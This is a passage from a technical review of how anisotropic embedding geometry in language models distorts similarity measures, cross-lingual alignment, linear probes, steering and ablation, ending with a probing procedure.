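| BLOOM-560M | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
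| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The disagreement between the measures is clearest for XGLM-4.5B. Its mixture score is level with that of OPT-6.7B, but its neighbourhood overlap and transfer score are close to those of BLOOM-7.1B.

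### How two components hid the language

In every model with a high mixture score, one or two principal components accounted for 98% of the variance at the layer where the score peaked. The score was therefore computed on at most two dimensions and left out up to 5,118 others. To see what the projection had removed, Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify a token's language from the full embedding, from the retained components and from the discarded remainder. In the middle layers of these models, accuracy was about 9% on the retained components and 96 to 99% on the remainder. Guessing among the ten languages would give 10%. On the full embedding, accuracy was at least 96% in every layer of every model.

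A plane without information about language would be expected to produce a high mixture score. The ten Gaussians nearly coincide in such a plane, so a token's own language fits best only about one time in ten, and the score is about 0.90. Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 and SmolLM3-3B scored 0.89.

The low scores are no more informative. The published formulas fit the Gaussians to the same tokens they score. For XGLM-4.5B, they estimate a covariance matrix in 1,702 dimensions from 10,000 tokens. Even if all ten languages had identical distributions, a token would fit its own language's Gaussian better, because it was used to estimate that Gaussian. For normally distributed data, the average advantage in log-likelihood is about 175, so the score would be close to 0. Much of the difference between XGLM and Qwen3 therefore reflects the number of retained components.

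Holmström and colleagues describe language identity as having moved to the directions that the projection discards. It may instead have stayed where it was while a few extreme tokens came to dominate the leading components. The massive activation that Chen and colleagues recorded in Qwen3-8B is probably large enough to cause this, in which case one component would mainly separate first tokens from all others.

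This would also fit the difference between families. The tokenizers of OPT and XGLM normally put a special marker before the text, while those of BLOOM and Qwen3 do not. If the sample left out such markers, it would contain tokens at position 0 only for BLOOM and Qwen3. Repeating the analysis without each sentence's first token would test this explanation.

The same doubt applies to changes during training. In BLOOM-1.1B, the mixture score rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between training steps 10,000 and 100,000. In the smallest BLOOM model, instruction tuning raised the score from 0.21 to 0.84 and reduced the number of retained components to two. Neighbourhood overlap rose only from 0.25 to 0.37. Some of the apparent growth in sharing may therefore come from the variance becoming more concentrated.

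### Which measures track transfer

Across the 21 models, neighbourhood overlap had the highest rank correlation with transfer and CKA the lowest.

| Measure | Correlation with transfer | Controlling for model size | Without OPT | Tasks with a significant correlation | p-value within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |
| Mixture score | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
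| Neuron correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Neighbourhood overlap | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |

The last column comes from a test that shuffled transfer scores only among models of the same family. Neighbourhood overlap was the only measure that still predicted transfer in this test, so Holmström and colleagues recommend it as the primary measure. Neuron correlation correlates highly with transfer mainly because of differences between families.

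The gap between correlations of 0.84 and 0.90 is small for 21 models. Even if the models were independent, the 95% intervals would run from about 0.64 to 0.93 and from about 0.77 to 0.96. Comparing languages within one model also gave a different order. The median correlation with a language's transfer was 0.77 for neuron correlation and 0.68 for neighbourhood overlap.

To check whether the common offset inflates neighbourhood overlap, Holmström and colleagues subtracted the layer's mean vector before measuring it. The peak score changed by at most 0.010 in any model. When they used averaged sentence embeddings instead of tokens, it changed by up to 0.127, with the largest shifts in very anisotropic models such as Qwen3-14B and SmolLM3. Mean subtraction doesn't correct an outlier coordinate with a large variance, so a check with standardized vectors would also be useful.

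Concentrated variance is a more likely cause of CKA's poor showing than the direction that all embeddings share, to which it has been attributed, because the formula removes each coordinate's mean before comparing anything. If one direction in each language holds nearly all the variance, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the sentences' positions along those two directions. When a model has a massive activation at the first token, averaging over a sentence's n tokens divides that value by n, so the dominant direction may largely track sentence length, which tends to be similar across translations. Concentrated variance can't explain the similar CKA values of OPT and XGLM, whose variance is spread over many components.

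The paper lists several limits. Models in a family share architecture, data and tokenizer, so the sample is closer to five independent cases than to 21. All are decoders, and the ten languages are well represented in training data. The results are correlational, and diverse training data could improve both sharing and transfer. Neighbourhood overlap also resembles the criterion, because transfer probably depends on languages mixing locally. The main text refers to validation accuracy as the basis for choosing learning rates, but an appendix refers to average accuracy in the target languages. Choosing them by target-language accuracy would make the transfer scores somewhat optimistic.

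Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had the best transfer and the most extreme anisotropy, so the geometry that spoiled the mixture score did not prevent transfer.

### Whitened alignment between languages

If anisotropy hides what languages share, whitening each language's embedding space before aligning the spaces should help. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) set out to confirm a version of this idea. They represented a concept, such as male versus female, as the average difference between the embeddings of paired words, then tried to transfer the concept's direction from one language to another.

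The standard method, Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation that best maps one language's vectors onto the other's. Acharya and colleagues whitened both spaces before rotating, then undid the whitening in the target language. They based the whitening on the output vectors of each language's tokens, following a theory in which this makes independent concepts perpendicular. They measured success by the cosine between the transported direction and the concept's actual direction in the target language.

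Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitened alignment beat plain Procrustes alignment in 50.3% of comparisons, with an average gain in cosine of 0.0009. A control that kept the variances of the whitening matrix but replaced its directions with random ones won 51.0% of comparisons, which was not significantly different from the result with the real directions (p = 0.95). The paper concludes that any benefit comes from damping the high-variance directions and not from the particular directions of the theory. But with a win rate of about half and a gain near zero, the experiment gives little evidence of any benefit.

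Acharya and colleagues' result does not contradict the gains Hämmerl and colleagues found from whitening multilingual sentence embeddings. Acharya and colleagues whitened with statistics of the output vectors, which does not necessarily make the contextual embeddings isotropic, and they tested the transport of a direction rather than a search for translations.

In a follow-up analysis, they ordered the directions of the output vectors by variance and measured how much of each concept direction lay in the leading ones. On average, the leading directions had to include 93% of the variance to cover half of a concept direction's squared length, compared with 76% for a random direction. Projecting onto the leading directions would therefore lose more of a typical concept than of a random vector. But Llama-3.2-3B showed no difference between concept and random directions on this measure, and in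 OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, concepts lay more in the leading directions than random vectors did.

### What to report beside a similarity score

Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting at least the average cosine of random pairs and the effective dimensionality. Neither measure identifies an outlier coordinate, so an analyst needs a few more statistics, all from the same layer and the same kind of text as the similarity score.

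| Diagnostic | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation of the cosine for random pairs | Inflated scores and unequal baselines |
| Largest coordinate's share of the average cosine and of the variance | A ranking that depends on one coordinate |
| Rank correlation between the scores before and after standardization | A ranking that depends on a few coordinates |
| Components needed for 98% of the variance, with and without first tokens | Variance that comes from a few extreme tokens |
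| Probe accuracy on the directions that a projection discards | Loss of the information under study |
| Scores by token position, punctuation and word frequency | Similarity that does not come from meaning |

Random baseline pairs should match the pairs under study in everything except the relation of interest. If the study compares English words with their Turkish translations, the baseline should pair English words with unrelated Turkish words of similar frequency. A cosine of 0.93 is unremarkable if these random pairs average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03, but strong evidence of similarity if they average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Reporting the score's percentile among the random pairs also makes scores comparable across layers and models, though it can't correct a ranking determined by a single coordinate.

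## How the geometry distorts probes

Holmström and colleagues' probes could identify a token's language even in extremely anisotropic layers. This is possible because a linear probe learns its own weights and bias, which can cancel the offsets and unequal scales that distort cosine similarity. The geometry affects probes less directly, through how researchers fit the weights and how they later use them.

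### What a linear probe can cancel

Let x be an embedding, written as a row, and let a probe predict from the score xw + b. Suppose we replace every embedding with x′ = (x − μ)A, where A is any invertible matrix. If we also change the weights to w′ = A⁻¹w and the bias to b′ = b + μw, then

$$x'w'+b'=(x-\mu)AA^{-1}w+b+\mu w=xw+b$$

An invertible affine map of the embeddings doesn't change which classes a linear probe can separate, because the probe's weights and bias can be adjusted to give every embedding the same score as before. Mean subtraction, standardization and full whitening are all invertible affine maps if every direction has some variance. All-but-the-top is not invertible because it deletes directions.

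A nonzero mean can prevent a linear probe from separating two classes only if the probe has no bias term. If the embeddings of one class lie at 5 and those of the other at 7 on a single axis, a probe without a bias gives both classes scores of the same sign. Subtracting the mean moves them to −1 and 1, and the same probe can then separate them by sign.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) use this argument to justify standardizing activations in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They trained probes to detect, for example, whether a driving scene contains a pedestrian. Standardizing does not change which concepts are linearly separable, but the variances of the coordinates differed so much between layers that training on raw activations might have made the layers hard to compare.

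Their argument is about which probes exist, but a probing experiment reports the probe that training finds. The argument also applies to that probe if the researcher minimizes the training error exactly, without a penalty on the weights, and the minimum is unique. Most probing experiments don't meet at least one of these conditions.

### Few examples and unfinished training

With fewer examples than coordinates, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, and infinitely many weight vectors do so. The fitting method determines which one results, and the result depends on the scale of the coordinates. For example, suppose the training set has one example per class, at (30, 1) and (−30, −1). Either coordinate alone separates them. Least squares by gradient descent, started from zero, finds the shortest weight vector that fits, which is proportional to (30, 1), so the first coordinate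 supplies 99.9% of the score. After standardization, the examples are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each coordinate supplies half.

The two probes make the same predictions on the training data but not on new examples where different coordinates point to different classes. Theodoridis and colleagues trained each two-class probe on 800 images, and their vectors from the language-model layers had several thousand coordinates, so standardization probably changed which probe they obtained.

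Unfinished training has a similar effect. When gradient descent minimizes half the mean squared error, each step of size η multiplies the remaining error in a principal direction's weight by 1 − ησ², where σ² is the direction's variance. The step size must stay below 2 divided by the largest variance, or training diverges. With variances of 900 and 1 and a step size of 1/900, the first weight is correct after one step, while the second has reached only 67% of its final value after 1,000 steps. If training stops there, the probe understates what the second direction encodes.

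A common offset also slows training, even though an exact fit would cancel it. For the shifted sphere described earlier, with an offset of squared length 6,912 and a variance of 1 in every direction, the step size has to be about 7,000 times smaller than for the same sphere centered at the origin. Adam compensates for differences in scale between coordinates, but less well for an offset or a dominant direction that many coordinates share.

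This may explain a failure reported in *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026). The paper studies Mamba, a recurrent architecture that updates a fixed-size state at each token instead of using attention. Wagh and Singh froze a 130-million-parameter Mamba model and trained a small neural classifier on its state after the last token of a sentence. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, these states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are acceptable English, the classifier gave all 1,043 validation sentences the same label, though 322 belonged to the other class.

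Wagh and Singh conclude that the classifier cannot learn any boundary because its input is effectively constant. But the same states gave 79.0% accuracy on SST-2, a sentiment test with two roughly equal classes, which would be impossible with a constant input. In their similarity experiment, the model's outputs at the ends of 32-token patches also had an average cosine of 0.9999, yet a classifier trained on those outputs learned something about CoLA. It had a Matthews correlation of 0.246, where 0 is the score of a classifier that always gives the same label and 1 is a perfect score.

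An average cosine of 0.9999 means that the part of a vector that differs between sentences is about 1% as long as the offset they share. Subtracting the mean would isolate that part, and multiplying it by 100 would restore its scale. Wagh and Singh's classifier starts with layer normalization, which normalizes each vector separately and so leaves most of a common offset in place. They suggest all-but-the-top as a follow-up but did not try it. An exact least-squares fit to centred states would show whether the information is missing or the training failed to find it.

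### What a penalty does to each direction

Ridge regression limits the size of the weights by adding λ times their summed squares to the squared error. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive its effect on each principal direction separately. This works because the embeddings' positions along different principal directions are uncorrelated, so the total error splits into one term per direction. Let z_j be the centred position of example j along one direction and f_j the centred target. The weight w minimizes

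$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(wz_j-f_j)^2+\lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

$$w=\frac{\sum_j z_jf_j}{\sum_j z_j^2+\lambda}=\frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between position and target. Without a penalty, the weight is cov/σ². The penalty therefore reduces the direction's contribution to the prediction to a share σ²/(σ² + λ/n) of its unpenalized size.

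Suppose a target has variance 1, and two uncorrelated directions, with standard deviations of 30 and 1, each have a correlation of 0.5 with it. Their covariances with the target are 15 and 0.5. Without a ridge penalty, the weights are 15/900 = 0.0167 and 0.5, and both directions contribute equally to the prediction. With λ/n = 1, the weights become 15/901 and 0.5/2, so the first direction keeps almost all of its contribution and the second loses half. The unexplained variance rises from 0.50 to 0.56, although the two directions are equally informative. The table shows the share each direction keeps. Its last column assumes that each direction is a single coordinate.

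| λ/n | Standard deviation 30 | Standard deviation 1 | Either one after standardization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 1% |

At λ/n = 100, the first direction contributes about 90 times as much as the second. Standardization avoids this imbalance. The penalty then shrinks both contributions equally, which does not affect a classifier that uses only the sign of the score.

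The same penalty can have almost no effect in one model and dominate in another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the average variance per coordinate within classes of text was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. With λ/n = 1, a direction of average variance would keep about 1% of its contribution in Llama and more than 99.9% in Gemma. Variances also differ between layers of the same model, so a plot of probe accuracy by layer at a fixed penalty partly reflects changes in scale.

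### Probing layers of low effective dimensionality

Ridge shrinkage along a direction depends only on that direction's variance relative to the penalty. A layer can therefore still be easy to probe when a few components hold nearly all the variance.

Li and Subramani's ridge probes for inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, kept an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at nearly all depths in English, even though the variance collapses into a few components in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The dominant components reduced the other directions to a tiny share of the total variance, but the probes could still read those directions. A researcher who kept only the leading components before probing could have found almost nothing, as with language identity in Holmström and colleagues' study.

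Li and Subramani also trained probes to identify a word's lexeme, the base form shared by "walk" and "walked". Accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the early layers and fell with depth. To see how much of this came from memorization, they trained the same kind of probe after giving each word form a random label. For lexemes, the probe was about as accurate on random labels as on real ones, while for inflection its accuracy was 0.4 to 0.6 lower on random labels. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a probe can therefore reach high accuracy just by memorizing the word list.

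One study reports that steering, adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, is less effective in layers with strongly compressed variance. But its measure of success was whether its own probe's prediction changed. Adding a vector v changes a linear probe's score by v·w, where w is the probe's weight vector, whatever the embedding is. The test therefore compares v with w and doesn't measure the model's behaviour.

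### Noise in low-variance directions

Leaving out the penalty avoids its bias towards high-variance directions but creates a different problem. Even a direction unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it in any finite sample, typically σ_vσ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the direction and the target. Dividing by the variance gives an unpenalized weight of about

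$$|w|\approx\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_v\sqrt n}$$

The weight on a useless direction grows without limit as the direction's variance shrinks. With 8,000 examples and a target of variance 1, a useless direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a weight of about 1.1. The useful direction in the earlier example, which has a standard deviation of 30, gets a weight of 0.0167. The probe's weight vector therefore points almost entirely along noise.

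Emneby and colleagues tested the consequences in Llama-2-7B. They trained probes to predict people's birth years from layer 8 activations at the last token of each of 8,000 names. To find out whether the model uses the direction a probe finds, they replaced one person's component along that direction with another person's. For example, they swapped in the value from someone born in the 1980s for that of someone born in the 1920s, and compared the decade the model then predicted with the second person's real decade, the 1980s. As a reference, they also trained a direction on the results of such swaps.

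| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the swap | Variance along the direction | Angle to the reference direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unpenalized probe predicted the birth year best, but swapping with it left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap, so the model's prediction had hardly changed. Swapping with the ridge probe roughly halved the error. The ridge probe also does not simply follow the direction of largest variance in the layer, because the first principal component has a variance of 25,570.

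The reading errors in the table come from the same examples that Emneby and colleagues used to fit the probes. With 4,096 coordinates and 8,000 examples, an unpenalized probe overfits heavily. In a single check with held-out people, its error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's stayed near 0.28. Under standard assumptions, an unpenalized probe with d coordinates and n training examples should have an error on new data of about (n/(n − d))² times its training error. For the 6,400 training examples in that check, this factor is 7.7, close to the observed ratio. So for new people, the unpenalized probe was worse both at reading the birth year and at changing it.

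The standard deviation along the ridge direction is about 13 times that along the unpenalized direction, so swapping natural values moves the activations much less along the unpenalized one. The result shows that the model does not depend on ordinary variation along the unpenalized direction, but leaves open what a larger change would do.

A small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states provides better evidence that a probe can read from a direction the model doesn't use. On held-out sequences, the unpenalized probe read the hidden-state probabilities about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, but steering along it had virtually no effect. One direction, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. This variance is probably rounding error, because the activations came from the output of a layer normalization, which leaves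 one direction constant by construction. Dropping that direction would not have made steering work, because a search among the seven components that held more than 99.9% of the squared weight found nothing that moved the model's output as intended.

*Pretty Linear Liars* is a workshop paper that uses one real language model and one target, with no train/test split apart from the held-out checks. Emneby and colleagues also chose the ridge penalty and the layer by how well interventions worked, which favours the ridge probe in that comparison. The argument about noise is standard statistics and does not depend on these choices.

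A very strong penalty lets in noise from the highest-variance directions. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to each direction's covariance with the target. Emneby and colleagues point out that a high-variance direction unrelated to the target then gets no weight, but this assumes that its sample covariance is exactly zero. In a sample of 8,000, a useless direction with a variance of 25,570 has a typical covariance of 1.8 with a unit-variance target, while a useful direction with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 has a covariance of only 0.5. In a layer with outlier coordinates, the penalty therefore has to be large enough to suppress the lowest-variance directions but small enough to keep the highest-variance ones from dominating the probe.

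### Reading a concept and changing it

Even a perfectly estimated probe may give the wrong direction for an intervention. Haufe and colleagues explained why in 2014 for decoders of brain activity. They distinguished a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, the way the signal appears in the measurements.

Suppose a concept has the value s = 1 or −1. The first coordinate is s + e and the second is e, where e is noise with a standard deviation of 3. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which leaves exactly s. Its weights, called the filter, are (1, −1), although the second coordinate contains no information about the concept. When s changes, only the first coordinate changes, so the pattern is (1, 0). Adding the filter to the activations also changes the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept. A probe that uses the pattern as its weights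 computes s + e and gets the sign of s right only 63% of the time.

The pattern equals the covariance matrix of the activations times the filter. If the activations varied equally in every direction within each class, the filter and pattern would be parallel. Any difference in their directions comes from anisotropy within the classes.

Sadeghi and Becker tested how much this matters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. If Δμ is the difference between the mean activations of two classes and Σ_W is the covariance within them, their directions are

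$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small λ gives a covariance-adjusted discriminant, which is a filter, and a very large λ gives the mean difference, which is the pattern. λ is expressed in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate.

They used true and false answers to questions to study truthfulness, and positive and negative reviews to study sentiment. They measured probing by the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 means guessing. For steering, they added the direction to the activations and measured the shift in the model's preference for true answers or positive words. They compared all directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences.

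Probing worked best near λ = τ, with scores of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ. In a sweep over ten layers, three models and both concepts, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probing directions in 59 of 60 cases. The two ranges overlapped in four of these cases and were fully separate in the other 55. The 60 cases are far from independent, since they come from only three models and two datasets.

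The loss from using a good probe as a steering direction is less stable. The table gives the steering effect at λ = τ as a fraction of the effect of the mean difference. The original experiment used different texts for the probe and the steering prompt, and a control experiment used matching texts.

| Concept | Model | Different texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
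| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, the probe direction steered much more weakly than the mean difference in every case except truthfulness in Gemma. This exception is mainly because the mean difference steered poorly there.

Gemma's mean differences were also poor probes, scoring 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet they steered the model. Sadeghi and Becker found that they contain a large component that neither probes nor steers. This component could come from an outlier coordinate. With 500 reviews per class, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1,000 differs between the class means by about 63 through chance alone. If the real difference between the classes has a length of 20, the estimated mean difference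 points mostly along the outlier. Sadeghi and Becker did not test this, but removing the largest coordinates and measuring again would be an easy check.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted to neutral text. A displacement transfers through the map from the first model to the second, but a probe needs the transpose of the reverse map, because it reads activations instead of adding to them. Probes transferred this way kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance score of the target model's own probe. Probes moved into Gemma with the rule for displacements kept at most 17%, and one scored below chance.

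### Mapping weights back after standardization

Probe weights and displacements also convert differently within one model when researchers standardize coordinates before probing. If a probe's weight on standardized coordinate i is w_i, its weight on the raw coordinate is w_i/σ_i, where σ_i is the coordinate's standard deviation. Converting a displacement to raw coordinates instead requires multiplying by σ_i. Treating w_i/σ_i as the place where the model stores the concept gives the most prominence to coordinates that barely vary.

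Suppose a probe gives equal weights to two standardized coordinates whose raw standard deviations are 30 and 0.1. The raw weights are proportional to 1/30 and 10, so the probe's direction lies almost exactly along the second coordinate. Ablating this direction, by removing each embedding's component along it, leaves the first coordinate practically unchanged.

Standardization also removes ridge regression's protection against noise in low-variance coordinates. For example, with λ/n = 1 and no standardization, the penalty shrinks the weight of the useless coordinate, whose standard deviation is 0.01, to almost nothing. After standardization, the penalty halves the weights of both this coordinate and the useful one, whose standard deviation is 30. Converting back to raw coordinates then makes the useless coordinate's weight about 67 times as large as the useful one's. Such a probe can predict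 accurately and still be a poor guide to what the model uses.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested probe directions in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones, and in two pretrained models fine-tuned on similar tasks. In a pretrained Mamba model, removing the probe's direction on the odd-or-even task lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. This small drop does not show that the model ignores the information, because the activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so removing it barely changed them. Jiang recommends not interpreting such a test if the direction carries less than three times the variation of a random direction.

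Most of the other probe directions passed this check by a wide margin, but the test still failed for another reason. After removing a direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs with the small models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. If a layer stores a value in two coordinates and the probe reads one, deleting that coordinate leaves the other copy. The model's performance may then drop only slightly even if it needs the information, while a large drop shows that it depends on the deleted copy.

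Jiang therefore removed directions one at a time, training a new probe after each removal, until the probe fell to chance or he reached a limit, which was 256 of 768 directions in the two pretrained models. On the odd-or-even task, Mamba lost 89% of its above-chance accuracy and Pythia lost 71%, compared with 1 to 2% when he removed the same number of random directions. Only 4 of 16 pretrained runs reached chance within the limit, so some of the information remained in the others. On a task of counting nested brackets, Pythia lost 42% even when he removed random directions, so the comparison was much less clear.

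### A procedure for an anisotropic layer

The steps below apply to a linear probe on one layer.

1. Split the data so that the same word, person or document never appears in both the training and test sets. Leave out first tokens and special markers unless the question concerns them.
2. Compute each coordinate's mean and standard deviation on the training set only. Drop coordinates whose variation is no larger than rounding error, then standardize the rest.
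3. Fit the probe with a bias term, by an exact method if possible. Otherwise train until the loss stops falling, and try several learning rates.
4. Choose the penalty on validation data, separately for every layer and model, from a range covering several powers of ten. Do not project onto the leading principal components first unless validation accuracy supports it.
5. Report test accuracy beside the accuracy of always guessing the most common class and the accuracy of the same kind of probe on random labels. Repeat the fit on raw activations. If the results differ much, the probe's accuracy depends on scale, and a claim that information is absent needs more examples or a better fit.
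6. To read the concept from new text, keep the standardized probe and its stored statistics. To steer the model, start from the mean difference, check it for outlier coordinates, and compare directions at equal side effects.
7. Before interpreting an ablation, measure the variance along the removed direction against random directions, and train a new probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe succeeds, remove more directions and compare the damage with that from random subspaces of the same size.
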